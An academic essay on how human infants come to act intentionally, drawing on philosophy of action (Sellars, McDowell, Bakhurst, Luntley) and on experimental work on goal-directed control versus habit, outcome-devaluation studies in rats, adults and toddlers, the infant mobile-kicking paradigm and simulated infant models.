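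His followers have had to explain what a child is doing before she has mastered a practice. Bakhurst (2015), in *Training, Transformation and Education*, quotes Meredith Williams, who holds that a beginner makes judgements and requests only by a courtesy that competent speakers extend to her. Sellars had likewise written that a small child's sounds are words only "by courtesy and anticipation". When Anna's grandmother waves back, she treats Anna's wave as a goodbye and so, on this view, makes it one. That seems right about the social meaning of the wave, but it doesn't explain how Anna will come to say goodbye without needing the courtesy.

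### Whether the learner must already be an agent

Critics say that training can't fill this gap. Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore complained that Wittgenstein never makes clear how a creature without a mind could learn anything from being trained. Luntley, in *Training, Training, Training*, turns the complaint into a dilemma. If "training" means an upbringing in which a child already understands a good deal, it can't explain how she came to understand anything. If it means conditioning, it is hard to see how it could produce understanding.

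Luntley models the dilemma on Fodor's argument that nobody learns a new concept. To learn the concept of a dog from experience, a child would have to notice what dogs have in common, and Fodor held that noticing this already requires the concept. He concluded that children learn only labels for concepts they were born with. Luntley thinks a similar difficulty arises if children learn through activity instead. A child who can't yet do something has to practise something else, and it is puzzling how that practice could give her the ability she lacks.

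Luntley answers with examples from sport. A tennis coach who wants to teach a topspin forehand has the beginner practise placing her front foot and standing side-on to the ball. Once she does this without thinking, she can notice and practise parts of the stroke that escaped her before. Someone learning to ride a bicycle does better to look at a point ahead than to concentrate on balancing, which she can't yet do. In each case, Luntley argues, the learner's conscious attention links the two activities. She attends to things slightly beyond what she has mastered, and she doesn't need a concept of them to do so. Other animals also attend to things, such as prey they are tracking, but he thinks human attention is inquisitive in a way that theirs is not. If so, the learner contributes something essential to her own training.

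These examples describe the experience of learning a skill very well. But unlike a one-year-old whose father is moving her hand, the tennis player has asked for lessons and is trying to follow instructions, so she is already an agent before the training begins.

Shaping also offers an answer to Luntley's puzzle that assumes less about the learner. Suppose Anna's parents at first praise any movement that brings her hand above her shoulder. Such movements become common, and in some of them her hand moves from side to side, which it hardly ever did before. Her parents can then praise only the side-to-side movements. Anna comes to do something new by repeating something else, and the explanation does not require her to search for the next step.

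Luntley could reply that this explains how Anna acquires a new movement, but not how she comes to see the point of it. That is a fair reply. The parties could agree that reinforcement is enough to produce the wave at the coat, but still disagree about whether it is enough for Anna to understand the wave as a goodbye. Even if Luntley is right about understanding, his argument shows only that the learner must be able to attend, and a child can attend to her grandmother's coat without intending to do anything about it.

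### Infants, parents and reason

Bakhurst's doubts about training come from thinking about infancy. He sympathises with John McDowell's view that human beings are born "mere animals" and become thinkers and intentional agents mainly by learning a language. Philosophers with this view usually rely on training to explain the earliest stage. Bakhurst thinks this poorly describes how parents and infants behave together, because the child herself does much to create the relationships in which she learns to speak.

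Bakhurst draws on the psychologist Michael Tomasello, who thinks that children can share attention and aims with a particular partner from around their first birthday, but are not comfortable with the norms of a group until about three. Bakhurst describes the early exchanges as closer to negotiation than to training. He also draws on Lev Vygotsky, whose best-known example is pointing. A baby reaches for something too far away, and her mother sees this and fetches the object. After many such episodes the baby stretches out her hand to her mother, and the failed reach has become a gesture. The mother's response gives the movement its new meaning, much as Sellars and Williams would expect. But the baby already seemed to be trying to get something before her mother responded.

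If gestures usually begin that way, accounts of training that start from a passive learner leave out something important. It doesn't follow that every trained movement begins with an attempt. Anna's wave began when her father picked up her hand, and a child who negotiates eagerly over toys may still have learned to wave by something close to conditioning.

Some philosophers go further and deny that human beings ever go through a stage before reason. Matthew Boyle criticises what he calls additive theories, which hold that human beings perceive and desire as other animals do and have the power to reason as an extra. He holds that reason transforms a rational creature's perceptions and desires, making them different in kind from an animal's. Andrea Kern applies a similar idea to childhood. She holds that a human infant already lives the life of a rational being, and that education develops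 the infant's reason rather than adding it. Similarly, according to *On Learning, Playfulness, and Becoming Human* (2018), Sebastian Rödl sees a distinctively rational consciousness at work when a child and an adult attend to something together.

If these philosophers are right, a theory that treats Anna and a pigeon as the same sort of learner is mistaken about what Anna is. But it is unclear whether this makes her wave intentional. Rational adults sneeze, blink and jerk their legs as they fall asleep, so a movement isn't intentional just because a rational being makes it. And if an infant counts as rational because of the kind of life she is beginning, her being rational may tell us little about what she can do now.

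*On Learning, Playfulness, and Becoming Human* objects that Rödl makes infancy too intellectual, and proposes play as a better starting point. In play, a child joins in with other people and responds to them before she can reflect on what they are doing together. The essay calls this learning non-intellectual but intelligent. This description fits peekaboo, and perhaps waving, which many families treat as a game. It also weakens the assumption that a child must be either responding mechanically or grasping a reason.

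The disagreement comes partly from different standards for agency. Bakhurst notes that McDowell requires conceptual thought and self-consciousness, whereas Tomasello requires only that a creature can represent a situation, consider how to act in it and monitor the likely results. Bakhurst sees no reason McDowell could not accept that infants and animals meet Tomasello's standard. A one-year-old could then be an agent in Tomasello's sense during her training and become one in McDowell's sense partly as a result of it.

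### What a description without agency leaves out

There is still a good case for describing Anna's training without treating her as an agent. This description avoids Sellars's regress and assumes less about a child who can't tell anyone what she has in mind. It also seems enough to explain why her waving comes to fit the custom.

Avoiding the regress requires only that the learner doesn't have to intend *the pattern*. A woman with a Scottish accent asks for a cup of tea on purpose, but her vowels follow a pattern she acquired as a child without intending to. Similarly, Anna could intend each wave as a way to get a smile without ever intending to be someone who waves when visitors leave. Sellars's phrase "as such" allows for this, because he claims only that fitting a trained pattern does not by itself make something an action.

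A theory that assumes less is better if it still explains everything it needs to, but leaving something out of a theory doesn't show that it doesn't exist. *Reinforcement learning accounts for moody conditional cooperation behavior*, for example, applies a Bush-Mosteller model to people playing a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player chooses whether to cooperate and earns an amount that depends on both choices. In the model, a player who has cooperated becomes more likely to do so again if the result satisfied her, and less likely if it disappointed her. The model has no term for the players' intentions, although they were presumably choosing on purpose. If it can describe their behaviour, then its ability to describe Anna's is not evidence that she lacks intentions.

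A history of reinforcement can explain why someone tends to do something without explaining what they intend on a particular occasion. A man's upbringing may explain why he says grace before meals, but not whether he is praying this evening or mumbling from habit. Similarly, months of praise may explain why Anna tends to wave at coats, but not what, if anything, she is trying to do when she waves at this one. Explanations by reinforcement and by intention can even support each other. Fred Dretske argued that learning is what allows an inner state to become a reason for behaviour.

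None of this shows that Anna has an intention. Anyone who thinks she has one should be able to point to behaviour that her history of rewards alone would not predict. There is reason to expect such behaviour even in simpler animals. *A cybernetic theory of persons* (Sachs, 2022) describes how Sellars's early work drew on the psychologist Edward Tolman, who argued from experiments with rats in mazes that associations formed by reward could not explain everything the rats learned. Tolman concluded that the rats had something like a map of the maze and used it to get what they wanted.

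If Anna stopped caring about smiles, under the Bush-Mosteller rule she would still be as likely as before to wave at the next coat, because p changes only after a response and its consequence. But if her waving is under goal-directed control, meaning that it depends on what she expects it to bring and whether she still wants that, she should wave less from the next departure.

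## Testing whether a trained response depends on its outcome

Suppose Anna has a cousin, Ben, who learned to wave in the same way and also waves whenever a visitor puts on a coat. Anna waves because she expects a smile and wants one, whereas Ben's wave is set off by the sight of the coat. Past smiles built up this connection, but he expects nothing when he waves. Their parents could watch them at the front door for a month without discovering the difference, because both children will keep waving as long as waving brings smiles and they like smiles.

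In learning theory, Ben's wave is a habit, meaning that a stimulus triggers it regardless of the outcome's current value. Anna's wave is goal-directed. An experimenter can tell the two apart only by changing the outcome and seeing whose behaviour changes with it.

### Two requirements

According to the Cambridge psychologist Anthony Dickinson, goal-directed control has two requirements, which de Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018) explain in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*. The learner must know that the response produces the outcome, and must be able to judge the outcome by the learner's current needs and desires and use that judgement in deciding whether to respond. A girl who has grown tired of smiles has no reason to stop waving if she never learned that waving produces them. If she did learn this but waves whether or not she wants a smile, her knowledge isn't controlling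 her waving.

*The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals* describes an experiment for each requirement. In contingency degradation, a rat learns to press a lever for food, and the experimenters then deliver the same food whether or not it presses. The rat presses less, which suggests that its pressing depended on the link between lever and food. In outcome devaluation, the experimenters keep that link but make the food less attractive. Devaluation tests both requirements, because a new dislike of the food can immediately reduce pressing only if the rat also knows that pressing produces it.

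### Stored and computed values

A little arithmetic shows why devaluation separates the two kinds of learner. Suppose that a press brings food with probability 0.9 and that the food is worth 1. One learner remembers the probability and checks what food is worth each time it might press. For this learner, a press is worth 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. Another learner keeps only a running average, V, of how well its presses have turned out, and adjusts it after each press:

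new V = V + a(r − V)

Here r is the value of the last press's outcome, and a is a learning rate like the one in the Bush-Mosteller rule. After enough training V settles at about 0.9, so both learners value a press equally and press equally often.

Suppose the food becomes worthless while both learners are away from the lever. The learner that computes the value gets 0.9 × 0 = 0 and has no reason to press again. The learner with the stored average still has 0.9, because it has not pressed since the change and keeps no record that the 0.9 came from food. Its average changes only when it presses. If a is 0.2, the average falls to 0.72 after one press for worthless food, 0.58 after two, and about 0.10 after ten.

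*Choice and goal-directed behavior in preschool children* (Klossek, Yu and Dickinson, 2011) describes a theory by Daw, Niv and Dayan in which one brain can both use the stored average and work out the consequences of each action. The stored average takes little computation to use and becomes reliable when a task is simple and familiar. Working out the consequences takes more computation but is worthwhile in complicated situations. In this theory, whichever method gives the more certain prediction controls what the animal does.

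### Devaluation in rats

Christopher Adams and Dickinson published the classic experiment in 1981. As Klossek and colleagues describe it, rats pressed a lever to earn one kind of food and received a second kind from time to time whatever they did. The experimenters then took the rats away from the lever and gave them an aversion to one of the foods. According to *Investigating habits*, Adams did this in a similar experiment by pairing the food with lithium chloride, which causes nausea, and the animals experienced the devalued food before they returned to the lever. Back at the lever, they could press freely, but no food came.

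Rats with an aversion to the food they had earned by pressing the lever pressed significantly less than rats with an aversion to the free food. The free food controlled for a general loss of appetite or a dislike of the place, which would have affected both groups because both had developed an aversion to something they used to eat near the lever. The groups differed in whether pressing had produced that food.

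If the experimenters had kept supplying the spoiled food during the test, each press would have lowered the stored average of a rat that relied on one. That rat would soon have pressed less, and so would have looked like a rat that knew what pressing produced. Withholding all food avoids this problem. It also lowers stored averages, which gives every rat a reason to press less, but it lowers them equally. Three unrewarded presses take an average of 0.9 down to 0.46 whether the missing food is delicious or disgusting. A general decline in pressing is therefore not evidence of goal-directed control, but a *larger* decline when the outcome has lost its value is.

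The amount of training can change the result. In 1982 Adams compared rats that had made 100 rewarded presses with rats that had made 500. Devaluing the food reduced pressing in the rats with 100 presses but not in those with 500. The extra training had apparently turned a goal-directed action into a habit.

In Dickinson's explanation, two associations contribute to each press, one between the lever and pressing and one between pressing and food. Every reward strengthens the association with the lever. The association with food requires evidence that food depends on pressing, including occasions when the rat doesn't press and gets nothing. A rat that presses steadily has few of these, so the association with the lever gradually becomes the main cause of its pressing.

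If this is right, having a choice should keep rats from forming habits, because whenever they choose one response, they see that the other's outcome does not arrive. Ruth Colwill and Robert Rescorla had found such an effect in the 1980s. Their rats learned two responses that earned different foods, and remained sensitive to devaluation of those foods despite extensive training. *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action* cites this among many studies in which long training did not produce habits.

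### The difficulty of producing habits in people

For some years the main evidence that overtraining works in people came from a 2009 experiment by Tricomi and colleagues. Sixteen participants pressed keys to earn two kinds of snack for one day, and fifteen did so for three days. They then ate one kind until they no longer wanted it. Afterwards, the one-day group pressed less for that snack, but the three-day group kept pressing.

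De Wit and colleagues tried to produce habits by overtraining in five experiments, two of which used Tricomi's task, and failed every time. In one experiment, 74 Cambridge students pressed foot pedals to avoid electric shocks to their wrists. Some practised two trials with each signal and others 33. The experimenters then disconnected the electrodes from one wrist and told the students that no more shocks would come there. The students with more practice were no more inclined to keep protecting the disconnected wrist.

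Two other teams failed to reproduce Tricomi's result but drew a different conclusion. Most people in both of their training groups kept pressing for a snack after eating their fill of it, so perhaps a single day was enough to form a habit. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, suspected that many of these people still wanted the snack. Someone who is full may want food for later, may think the experimenter hopes they will earn more, or may press because the alternative is to sit doing nothing.

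To avoid this, Vázquez-Millán and colleagues replaced the snacks with pictures of diamonds and gold bars that were worth money. After training, the students read a message saying that one of the two would now cost them money. Of the 107 students in the analysis, 55 had trained for one day and 52 had trained for three days, with six times as much practice. The extra practice made no difference, and most students in both groups adjusted their behaviour after the message. Those who carried on as before tended to be those for whom the devaluation had worked badly, and some seemed to have misunderstood the message. The researchers found the same connection when they reanalysed the data from the two snack experiments.

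I find this persuasive about the snacks, but a written warning about money also encourages people to stop and think, so it is a poor way to detect a habit. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues think that people usually have enough self-control to override habits in tasks like these. They cite experiments in which people responded habitually when they had to answer very fast but adjusted when they had more time.

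These adult studies are relevant to the research on children because they show that people can fail a devaluation test for different reasons. Someone who keeps responding after the outcome has been devalued may be acting out of habit, may still want the outcome, or may know they should stop but be unable to.

### When children become sensitive to the outcome

In 2008 Klossek, Russell and Dickinson adapted the devaluation test for children between 1 and 4 years old. The children learned to operate two touchscreen icons, each of which played clips from a different cartoon. The experimenters then showed one cartoon repeatedly until it lost its appeal. In the test both icons were available, but neither played anything.

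*Sensorimotor Contingencies as a Key Drive of Development* (Jacquey, Baldassarre and colleagues, 2019) reports results for three age bands. Children of all ages learned what to do, and all came to prefer the cartoon they had seen less of. When no cartoon was playing, children aged 27 to 37 months and 37 to 48 months also favoured the icon that used to play the preferred cartoon, but the preference did not guide the choice of icon in those aged 16 to 27 months.

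Kenward, Folke and colleagues (2009), in *Goal directedness and decision making in infants*, used a simpler task with a single action. Children of 14, 19 and 24 months learned to press a button to get an object out of a box. The experimenters then made the object *more* valuable for some of them, while control children did something unrelated. The object then disappeared, and the experimenters watched to see who would press the button to get it back. Among the 24-month-olds, those for whom the object had gained value were more likely to press than the controls. At 14 and 19 months, the increase in value made no difference.

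Both studies put the change at around the second birthday. If they are right, a child who learns to wave at twelve months may wave for a year before any response she has learned in this way depends on how much she values its outcome. This would support the order claim, at least for intentions that depend on wanting a result. However, Jacquey and colleagues' review lists only these two experiments of this kind with children under two, and the youngest children could have failed for several other reasons.

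### Why the youngest children might fail

Given the adult studies, an obvious possible explanation is that the devaluation was too weak. Klossek and colleagues report that the 2008 experiment included a check on this. When the responses yielded clips, children between 18 and 48 months preferred the one that yielded the less familiar cartoon. The repetition therefore probably had some effect on the youngest, although a group can show an average preference even if some children in it did not mind the repetition at all. The evidence from the button experiment is less clear. Jacquey and colleagues say that the change in value worked at every age, but Kenward and colleagues acknowledge that the younger children might not have come to want the object.

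Memory might also explain the youngest children's results. They probably hadn't forgotten everything within a few minutes, since Jacquey and colleagues report that infants of 18 months can remember what their actions do for about three months. But a toddler could remember that touching the icons is fun without remembering which icon went with which cartoon. The button task didn't require children to keep two outcomes apart, and the 14- and 19-month-olds still showed no sensitivity. Kenward and colleagues think these children may not have learned exactly what the button produced. They might have learned only that pressing it was worthwhile, like the learner that stores the value 0.9 but not the food.

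The test may also have been poorly suited to young children. In the 2008 experiment every successful response had started a cartoon, and Klossek and colleagues say that many children gave up almost at once when nothing happened. A child who stops after touching the screen twice provides very little evidence about which icon she prefers.

Jacquey and colleagues suggest that children's growing ability to inhibit responses might play a part. A toddler who is bored with a cartoon might be unable to hold back from touching its icon, much as adults revert to old responses under time pressure. This could help explain the touchscreen results, but it fits the button experiment poorly. In that experiment the object's value increased, so a child sensitive to the change had to press more, which required no inhibition.

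Kenward and colleagues offer another explanation, in which the failure is real. The younger children may have known what the button did and wanted the object, but failed to combine that knowledge and desire when deciding what to do. None of the results rules this out.

### How the training affects the result

A later experiment makes it harder to treat failure as a sign of immaturity. In 2011 Klossek and colleagues tested 42 children aged 3 to 4, well past the age at which children had succeeded before. The screen showed a red and a green butterfly, and touching one of them between one and five times started a clip. The number of touches needed varied so that the children would get used to touches that did nothing and would give up less quickly in the test.

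Half the children saw both butterflies on every trial and chose between them, while the other half saw one at a time in a mixed order. Children in both groups watched about ten clips from each cartoon, so they had almost the same experience of what the butterflies produced. The experimenters then played three clips from one cartoon five times and gave the children a minute with both butterflies, during which no clips played.

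The children who had been choosing all along preferred the butterfly whose cartoon was still fresh. The others touched both butterflies about equally. The sudden appearance of two butterflies does not seem to have confused them, because they touched the one for the fresh cartoon about as often as the choosers did (0.32 times a second against 0.35). The difference between the groups in sensitivity to devaluation was barely statistically significant (p = 0.044), so the result needs repeating, though it agrees with the earlier research on rats.

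Dickinson's theory explains why choosing might matter. A child who could choose, and touched the red butterfly, saw that the green one's cartoon did not play. This was evidence that the cartoon depended on touching the green butterfly. A child given one butterfly at a time never saw that no cartoon played when it was left untouched. Alternatively, these children may have had no reason to notice which butterfly went with which cartoon, since they could touch only the one in front of them. In either case, the explanation is what they learned, not their age. Long practice does not explain their behaviour either, since they had trained for only about six minutes.

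Anna's waving lessons were more like the training with one butterfly, because her father taught her one response to one cue and never offered her a choice between gestures with different results. Her wave might therefore be a habit even at three, when she could choose a cartoon for its own sake. This is also uncertain, because the two-year-olds in the button experiment had learned a single action too, and they passed. Klossek and colleagues warn that the procedures differ too much for a direct comparison.

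Testing Anna herself would be difficult. Her family would need to teach her a second gesture with a different reward, such as clapping to make someone sing, and then make one of the rewards less appealing. They could sing the song until she was sick of it. It is much harder to see how they could make her tire of her grandmother's smiles, and if they failed, her continued waving would not show whether it depended on those smiles.

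### What passing and failing show

A child who passes represents what her response will bring about, and how much she currently values that outcome helps control whether she responds. This is more than expecting a result. Jacquey and colleagues describe an experiment in which infants of 6 and 8 months could make a picture appear by looking at a red disk. They soon began to look towards the picture's location before it appeared. A computer model that learned only by reinforcement made the same anticipatory glances, although it had no goals.

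Castelfranchi (2022), in *Purposiveness of Human Behavior*, explains how an expectation can be present without being a goal. In his "anticipatory classifier", a situation triggers an action together with an expectation of its result. Getting the expected result strengthens the connection for next time, but the expectation did not select the action. With a true goal, the agent first compares the goal with the way things are, then looks for an action that would reduce the difference. Ben might therefore expect a smile when he waves at a coat. If that expectation affects him only afterwards, when it is met or disappointed, he would still fail the devaluation test.

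Passing does not show that a child has a first-person intention. The learner in the example multiplied 0.9 by the value of food, and neither number represents who is going to press the lever. The learner doesn't need to represent this, for the same reason that Perry can reach for his beer without representing whose arm he is moving. Moderately trained rats also pass, so anyone who thinks that passing requires the thought "I shall do A" must attribute that thought to rats. The test also doesn't measure prior intentions, because the child responds to an icon or a button already in front of her.

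A child can pass this test without being aware of her reasons. In *Two Kinds of Purposive Action*, Butterfill (2001) distinguishes actions that occur because they are reasonable from actions that occur because the agent *takes* them to be reasonable. In his example, Ayesha finds herself kissing Tom to console him. She is sure of her purpose but doesn't at first know why a kiss should console him. Once she has worked it out, she carries on, now also acting on reasons she is aware of. Butterfill says that infants, dogs and rats act purposively without reflecting on reasons. A two-year-old who presses the button because she wants the object may be like Ayesha before she works it out, or may lack any capacity for such reflection. Whether goal-directed control uses concepts at all is a separate question, and Shea (2008) proposes to study the human system by investigating how far it does.

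Passing the test is evidence of two states that closely resemble the belief and desire in Davidson's original version of the standard story. The child has information that pressing the button produces the object, and she wants the object. Davidson would have refused to call a rat's information a belief, and a philosopher who agrees with him may say the same about a toddler's. But the experiments show that the information and the wanting together produce the response, which no one could learn by watching a child wave at the door.

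Failing a devaluation test is less informative than passing one, even when the devaluation has worked. Castelfranchi gives the example of a driver who once had to decide to stop at each red light and now does so automatically. On a closed road with no police and no other cars, she might well stop at one from habit. She would then fail the test, but this would not show that she cannot stop on purpose, or that she is not driving somewhere on purpose at the time. Likewise, a child's failure is evidence only about the response that the experimenters trained. A toddler who keeps touching the icon of a cartoon that bores her may still go looking for a toy she wants.

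## What young infants learn when their movements have effects

Babies learn to produce effects long before they can press buttons or wave. In 1969 the psychologists Carolyn and David Rovee ran a ribbon from each baby's leg to the mobile over the crib. Kicking shook the mobile, and the babies soon kicked more. If those kicks were intentional, then intentional action begins in the first months of life, well before children pass devaluation tests.

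### The mobile experiment

Researchers use this procedure with infants between 2 and 6 months old, according to Lancaster University's *Mobile conjugate reinforcement*. *Making the World Behave* describes the usual steps. For the first three minutes, the ribbon runs from the baby's leg to an empty stand, which gives a baseline rate of kicking. For the next nine minutes, it runs to the stand that holds the mobile, and harder kicking moves the mobile more. For the last three minutes, it runs to the empty stand again. At 3 months, kicking rises to three or four times its baseline rate, according to *The coordination dynamics of mobile conjugate reinforcement*. Researchers usually say that a baby has learned if her rate reaches one and a half times the baseline.

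To test whether babies kick more simply because a moving mobile excites them, the Rovees included babies whose mobile an experimenter moved. These babies did not kick more. In *Meaning from movement and stillness*, Sloan, Jones and Kelso (2023) tested the same 16 infants, aged 3 to 4 months, both when they moved the mobile themselves and when an experimenter moved it regardless of what they were doing. In the second condition, the babies' foot movement fell by 34 per cent, and they tended to freeze and watch.

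Individual babies differ widely from these averages. In *Individual differences in how infants change behaviours from spontaneous to instrumental*, Fujihira, Watanabe and Taga (2025) tied a string from the mobile to one arm of each of 185 infants for ten minutes. On average, the 3-month-olds moved that arm more than before from the sixth minute on, while the 2-month-olds did so only in the last two minutes. But 102 of the infants showed no increase. They had already been moving a lot before the string was attached, and they ended up about as active as the others. The researchers then simulated infants with a model by Kelso and Fuchs (2016), in which limb and mobile drive each other. They reproduced the different learning curves by varying only how much each simulated infant moved at the start.

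This makes it risky to judge a single baby by her rate of movement. A baby who lies still during the two-minute baseline will seem to have learned when she becomes active again, and a lively one may learn something without moving more. Fujihira and colleagues call the learned movements "instrumental" because they are not sure that the infants have a goal. Tcaci Popescu, Dauphin and colleagues (2021) say in *6-Month-Old Infants’ Sensitivity to Contingency in a Variant of the Mobile Paradigm* that the experiment seems to work less reliably in laboratories than in homes.

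### What the extra kicking might mean

Reinforcement alone might explain the increase. Seeing the mobile move would make kicking more likely, as smiles made waving more likely for Anna, and the baby would not need to expect anything. Alternatively, she might detect the contingency, learning that the mobile moves when her leg does and otherwise stays still. The most generous explanation is that she has a sense of agency, so she experiences herself as making the mobile move.

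Detecting a contingency requires less than a sense of agency. A baby could learn that the mobile moves with her leg in the same way as she learns that the room gets brighter when the curtains open. *What senses of agency can infants have?* points out that the term "sense of agency" covers several experiences, such as those of acting and of volition, and that these need different capacities. A baby might feel that she is moving her leg without realising that she is moving anything else.

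### Simulated babies

Zaadnoordijk, Otworowska and colleagues (2018), in *Can infants' sense of agency be found in their behavior?*, built a simulated infant, or "babybot", that did not represent causes and effects. It still came to move the connected limb more than the others. They concluded that more frequent movement is not enough to show that a baby has a sense of agency.

Xu and Triesch (2026), in *Infants and Mobiles*, describe a similar program that is simple enough to follow by hand. Each of its four simulated limbs starts with a 0.2 probability of moving at any step. If a limb moves and the mobile swings, that limb's probability goes up by 1 per cent, and if the mobile doesn't swing, it goes down by half a per cent. The probability for the leg connected to the mobile rises every time that leg moves. An arm's probability rises only if the arm and the connected leg move at the same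 step. At first this happens in one out of five arm movements, so on average each arm movement changes the arm's probability by 0.2 × 1 − 0.8 × 0.5 = −0.2 per cent. The connected leg therefore comes to move more often than the arms, although nothing in the program represents it as the cause of the swinging.

By the same arithmetic, once the leg is moving more than a third of the time, arm movements start to increase too, because the mobile is swinging so often. Fujihira and colleagues found that infants moved their unconnected arm more. This could be a by-product of reinforcement, or a baby's arms may just tend to move together, though some people might take it for excitement or exploration.

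The babies' behaviour after the ribbon comes off is harder to explain this way. Kicking should decline once the reinforcement stops, but some babies briefly kick more. Psychologists call this an extinction burst, and some interpret it as an attempt to get the mobile moving again.

In *From movement to action* (2020), Zaadnoordijk and colleagues used EEG to record electrical activity from the scalps of infants aged 3 to 4.5 months. The infants learned that moving a limb set off sights and sounds, and then the effects stopped. In some infants, the missing effect was followed by a mismatch response, a brain signal that occurs when something departs from a learned pattern. These infants also had a stronger burst of movement in the limb that had produced the effects. Zaadnoordijk and colleagues took this as a sign of a causal model linking action and effect, and concluded that the sense of agency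 is only beginning to emerge at this age.

The mismatch response is good evidence that some of the infants expected an effect. It is weaker evidence that they thought they were causing it, because people also show such responses when somebody else plays a wrong note in a series of tones.

The burst itself does not require a sense of agency either. Xu and Triesch wrote a rule that makes a program repeat a movement more when its result is surprising. According to their abstract, adding this rule to even a simple reinforcement program can produce a burst. *A computational model of infant sensorimotor exploration in the mobile paradigm* (Spisak and colleagues, 2025) reports occasional bursts in a simulated infant that predicts the results of its movements but has no separate mechanism for surprise or agency.

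A simulation can show that a mechanism could produce the behaviour, but not that babies have that mechanism. Cuevas, Adler and colleagues (2024) make a related criticism of another model of the mobile experiment in *Commentary on the scientific rigor of Sen and Gredebäck's simulation*, arguing that such models need parameters taken from real data. Xu and Triesch's program closely matches published kicking rates, but they chose the strength of its surprise rule to produce that match.

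Xu and Triesch also suggest an experiment that could separate reinforcement from causal learning. Suppose the mobile turns by itself and *stops* whenever the baby moves one particular leg. A program rewarded by the mobile's movement will learn to keep that leg still. Their causal program compares what the mobile does after each movement with what it does in general, and favours limbs that make any difference, so it will move the leg more. They leave the trial with real babies to future research. If the babies did move that leg more, researchers would still have to check that they didn't simply enjoy seeing the mobile stop.

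Causal learning would be useful to a baby because much of the movement she sees has nothing to do with her. In the simulations of *From Kicking to Causality* (2025), a learner rewarded for what it perceives succeeds only when it alone moves the mobile, while a learner rewarded for its own influence also succeeds when outside forces move it too. Nobody has shown which learner a 3-month-old resembles.

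Reinforcement is enough to explain the kicking at 2 months. By 3 or 4 months some infants probably also expect the effect, though the only evidence is one EEG study. Blumberg and Adolph (2023) also point out that the cortex does not control limb movements at birth and takes over only gradually during the first year and beyond, so a young baby's kicks may reveal little about what she understands.

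### A moment of discovery?

Sloan and colleagues make the much bolder claim that researchers can use the mobile experiment to observe "conscious agency" as it emerges. They compare the change to a phase transition, such as water suddenly freezing, except that the system that changes is the baby and the mobile together.

To find the moment of discovery, the researchers looked for the point when each baby's activity increased most sharply. Among babies whose activity rose enough to meet the usual standard for learning, this point came early, midway or late in the session, and the babies who reached it early had the largest increases. One boy doubled his activity within a minute, while one girl was still speeding up slowly after six minutes. The babies typically moved for about three seconds and then paused for about two. The researchers are right that these pauses matter, because a baby who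 kicked without stopping could not find out whether the mobile would have moved anyway.

However, any uneven record of a baby's activity has a steepest point, and she might speed up suddenly because she has found a kick that works well, without thinking about who is making the mobile move. Kelso, in *How Do Babies Realize They Can Influence the World?*, mentions a child who doubled her activity but showed no such signs of discovery, so even the researchers don't treat a large increase as sufficient evidence. The foot's movements also correlated much more strongly with the mobile's once the two were connected (0.73, against 0.24 when the experimenter controlled the mobile). But the apparatus turned the mobile whenever the foot moved far enough, so the correlation would have risen whatever the baby understood.

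Sloan and colleagues also offer two arguments against reinforcement. Since babies freeze when the mobile first moves, they doubt that its movement simply rewards kicking. This doesn't follow, because a rat rewarded with food for pressing a lever also stops pressing while it eats. Their better argument is that the babies stayed active after the ribbon came off, moving the foot 10.3 metres a minute, about as much as in their most active minute with the mobile connected. The researchers think the babies were trying to get the connection back.

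But the babies had been nearly as active before they controlled anything. They moved the foot about 6.1 metres a minute while the experimenter was moving the mobile. If that was 34 per cent below their average with a motionless mobile, the earlier average was about 9.2 metres a minute. The mobile was motionless again after the ribbon came off, so much of the activity that looks like an attempt to regain control could be how these babies move when nothing overhead is distracting them. Even if some of them were trying to regain control, the measurements don't show that they were conscious of being agents.

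### Control

Bednarski, Musholt and Grosse Wiesmann (2022) argue in *Do infants have agency?* that even minimal agency requires control over one's movements, which researchers have not been measuring. They argue that the mobile experiment shows only that infants combine information from different senses and learn reinforced movements. In *Infants in Control*, Bednarski, Rothmaler and colleagues (2025) imagine a doctor tapping a baby's knee. The leg might kick by reflex, or the baby might kick because she doesn't want the doctor to hit her. The two kicks could look the same, so researchers have to change the circumstances and see whether the baby adapts, as with Anna's and Ben's waves.

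An extinction burst doesn't meet this standard. The article cites an experiment in which infants, after losing the mobile, kicked more with both legs, not just the connected one, which looks more like frustration than an attempt to restore the effect. The EEG study did find a burst specific to one limb, but mainly in the infants with the mismatch response.

The 2025 experiment tested control directly in 45 infants aged 6 to 10 months. It used eye movements because infants can direct their eyes earlier than their limbs. A picture with objects in two opposite corners appeared for five seconds before a plain colour covered it. The objects were sometimes in one pair of corners and sometimes in the other. Wherever the infant looked on the cover, a small square vanished and revealed the picture beneath. The infants looked more at the corners that hid the objects, though a baby who only enjoyed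 making squares vanish could have looked anywhere. They kept favouring those corners after their gaze stopped removing the cover.

The infants may only have been looking back at where they had seen something interesting. Bednarski and colleagues argue against this because the preference grew in the second half of the scratching phase, whereas a leftover habit of looking would have been strongest at the start. But I'd expect the preference to grow either way, because by then parts of the objects were visible and could attract the infants' gaze. The researchers excluded looks at visible parts only for the final phase, after the scratching had stopped working. Trials in which looking never uncovered anything would help. If the infants searched the same corners just as much in those trials, the preference would have little to do with controlling the picture.

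The result still goes beyond the mobile experiments, because the infants adjusted where they looked from one trial to the next. Together with the evidence that infants of 6 and 8 months anticipate the effect of a glance, it makes detection of a contingency the best explanation at this age. Some control is likely but not yet proved. Bednarski and colleagues do not claim to have found a sense of agency. They think it is impossible to test how an infant who can't talk perceives her situation.

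### Means and ends

The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget had tried something like the mobile experiment on his son Laurent in the 1920s. He ran a string from Laurent's hand to some rattles above the cradle, and Laurent was soon shaking them. Piaget did not think this was fully intentional. He thought a baby of this age comes across an interesting result and then repeats whatever she was doing, so she has no goal until the movement has already achieved it. He also saw babies use a movement that had once worked to try to influence things it could not affect, such as arching their backs to make a distant performance continue. A baby who does that has not understood how she produces effects, even if she feels that she produces them.

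According to Piaget, intentional behaviour begins when a child separates means from ends, usually between 8 and 12 months. The child starts with a goal and does something else in order to reach it. Piaget's son Laurent did this slightly early, at seven months, when he hit his father's hand out of the way to get a matchbox held behind it. He already knew how to hit and grasp things, but here he hit one thing so that he could grasp another.

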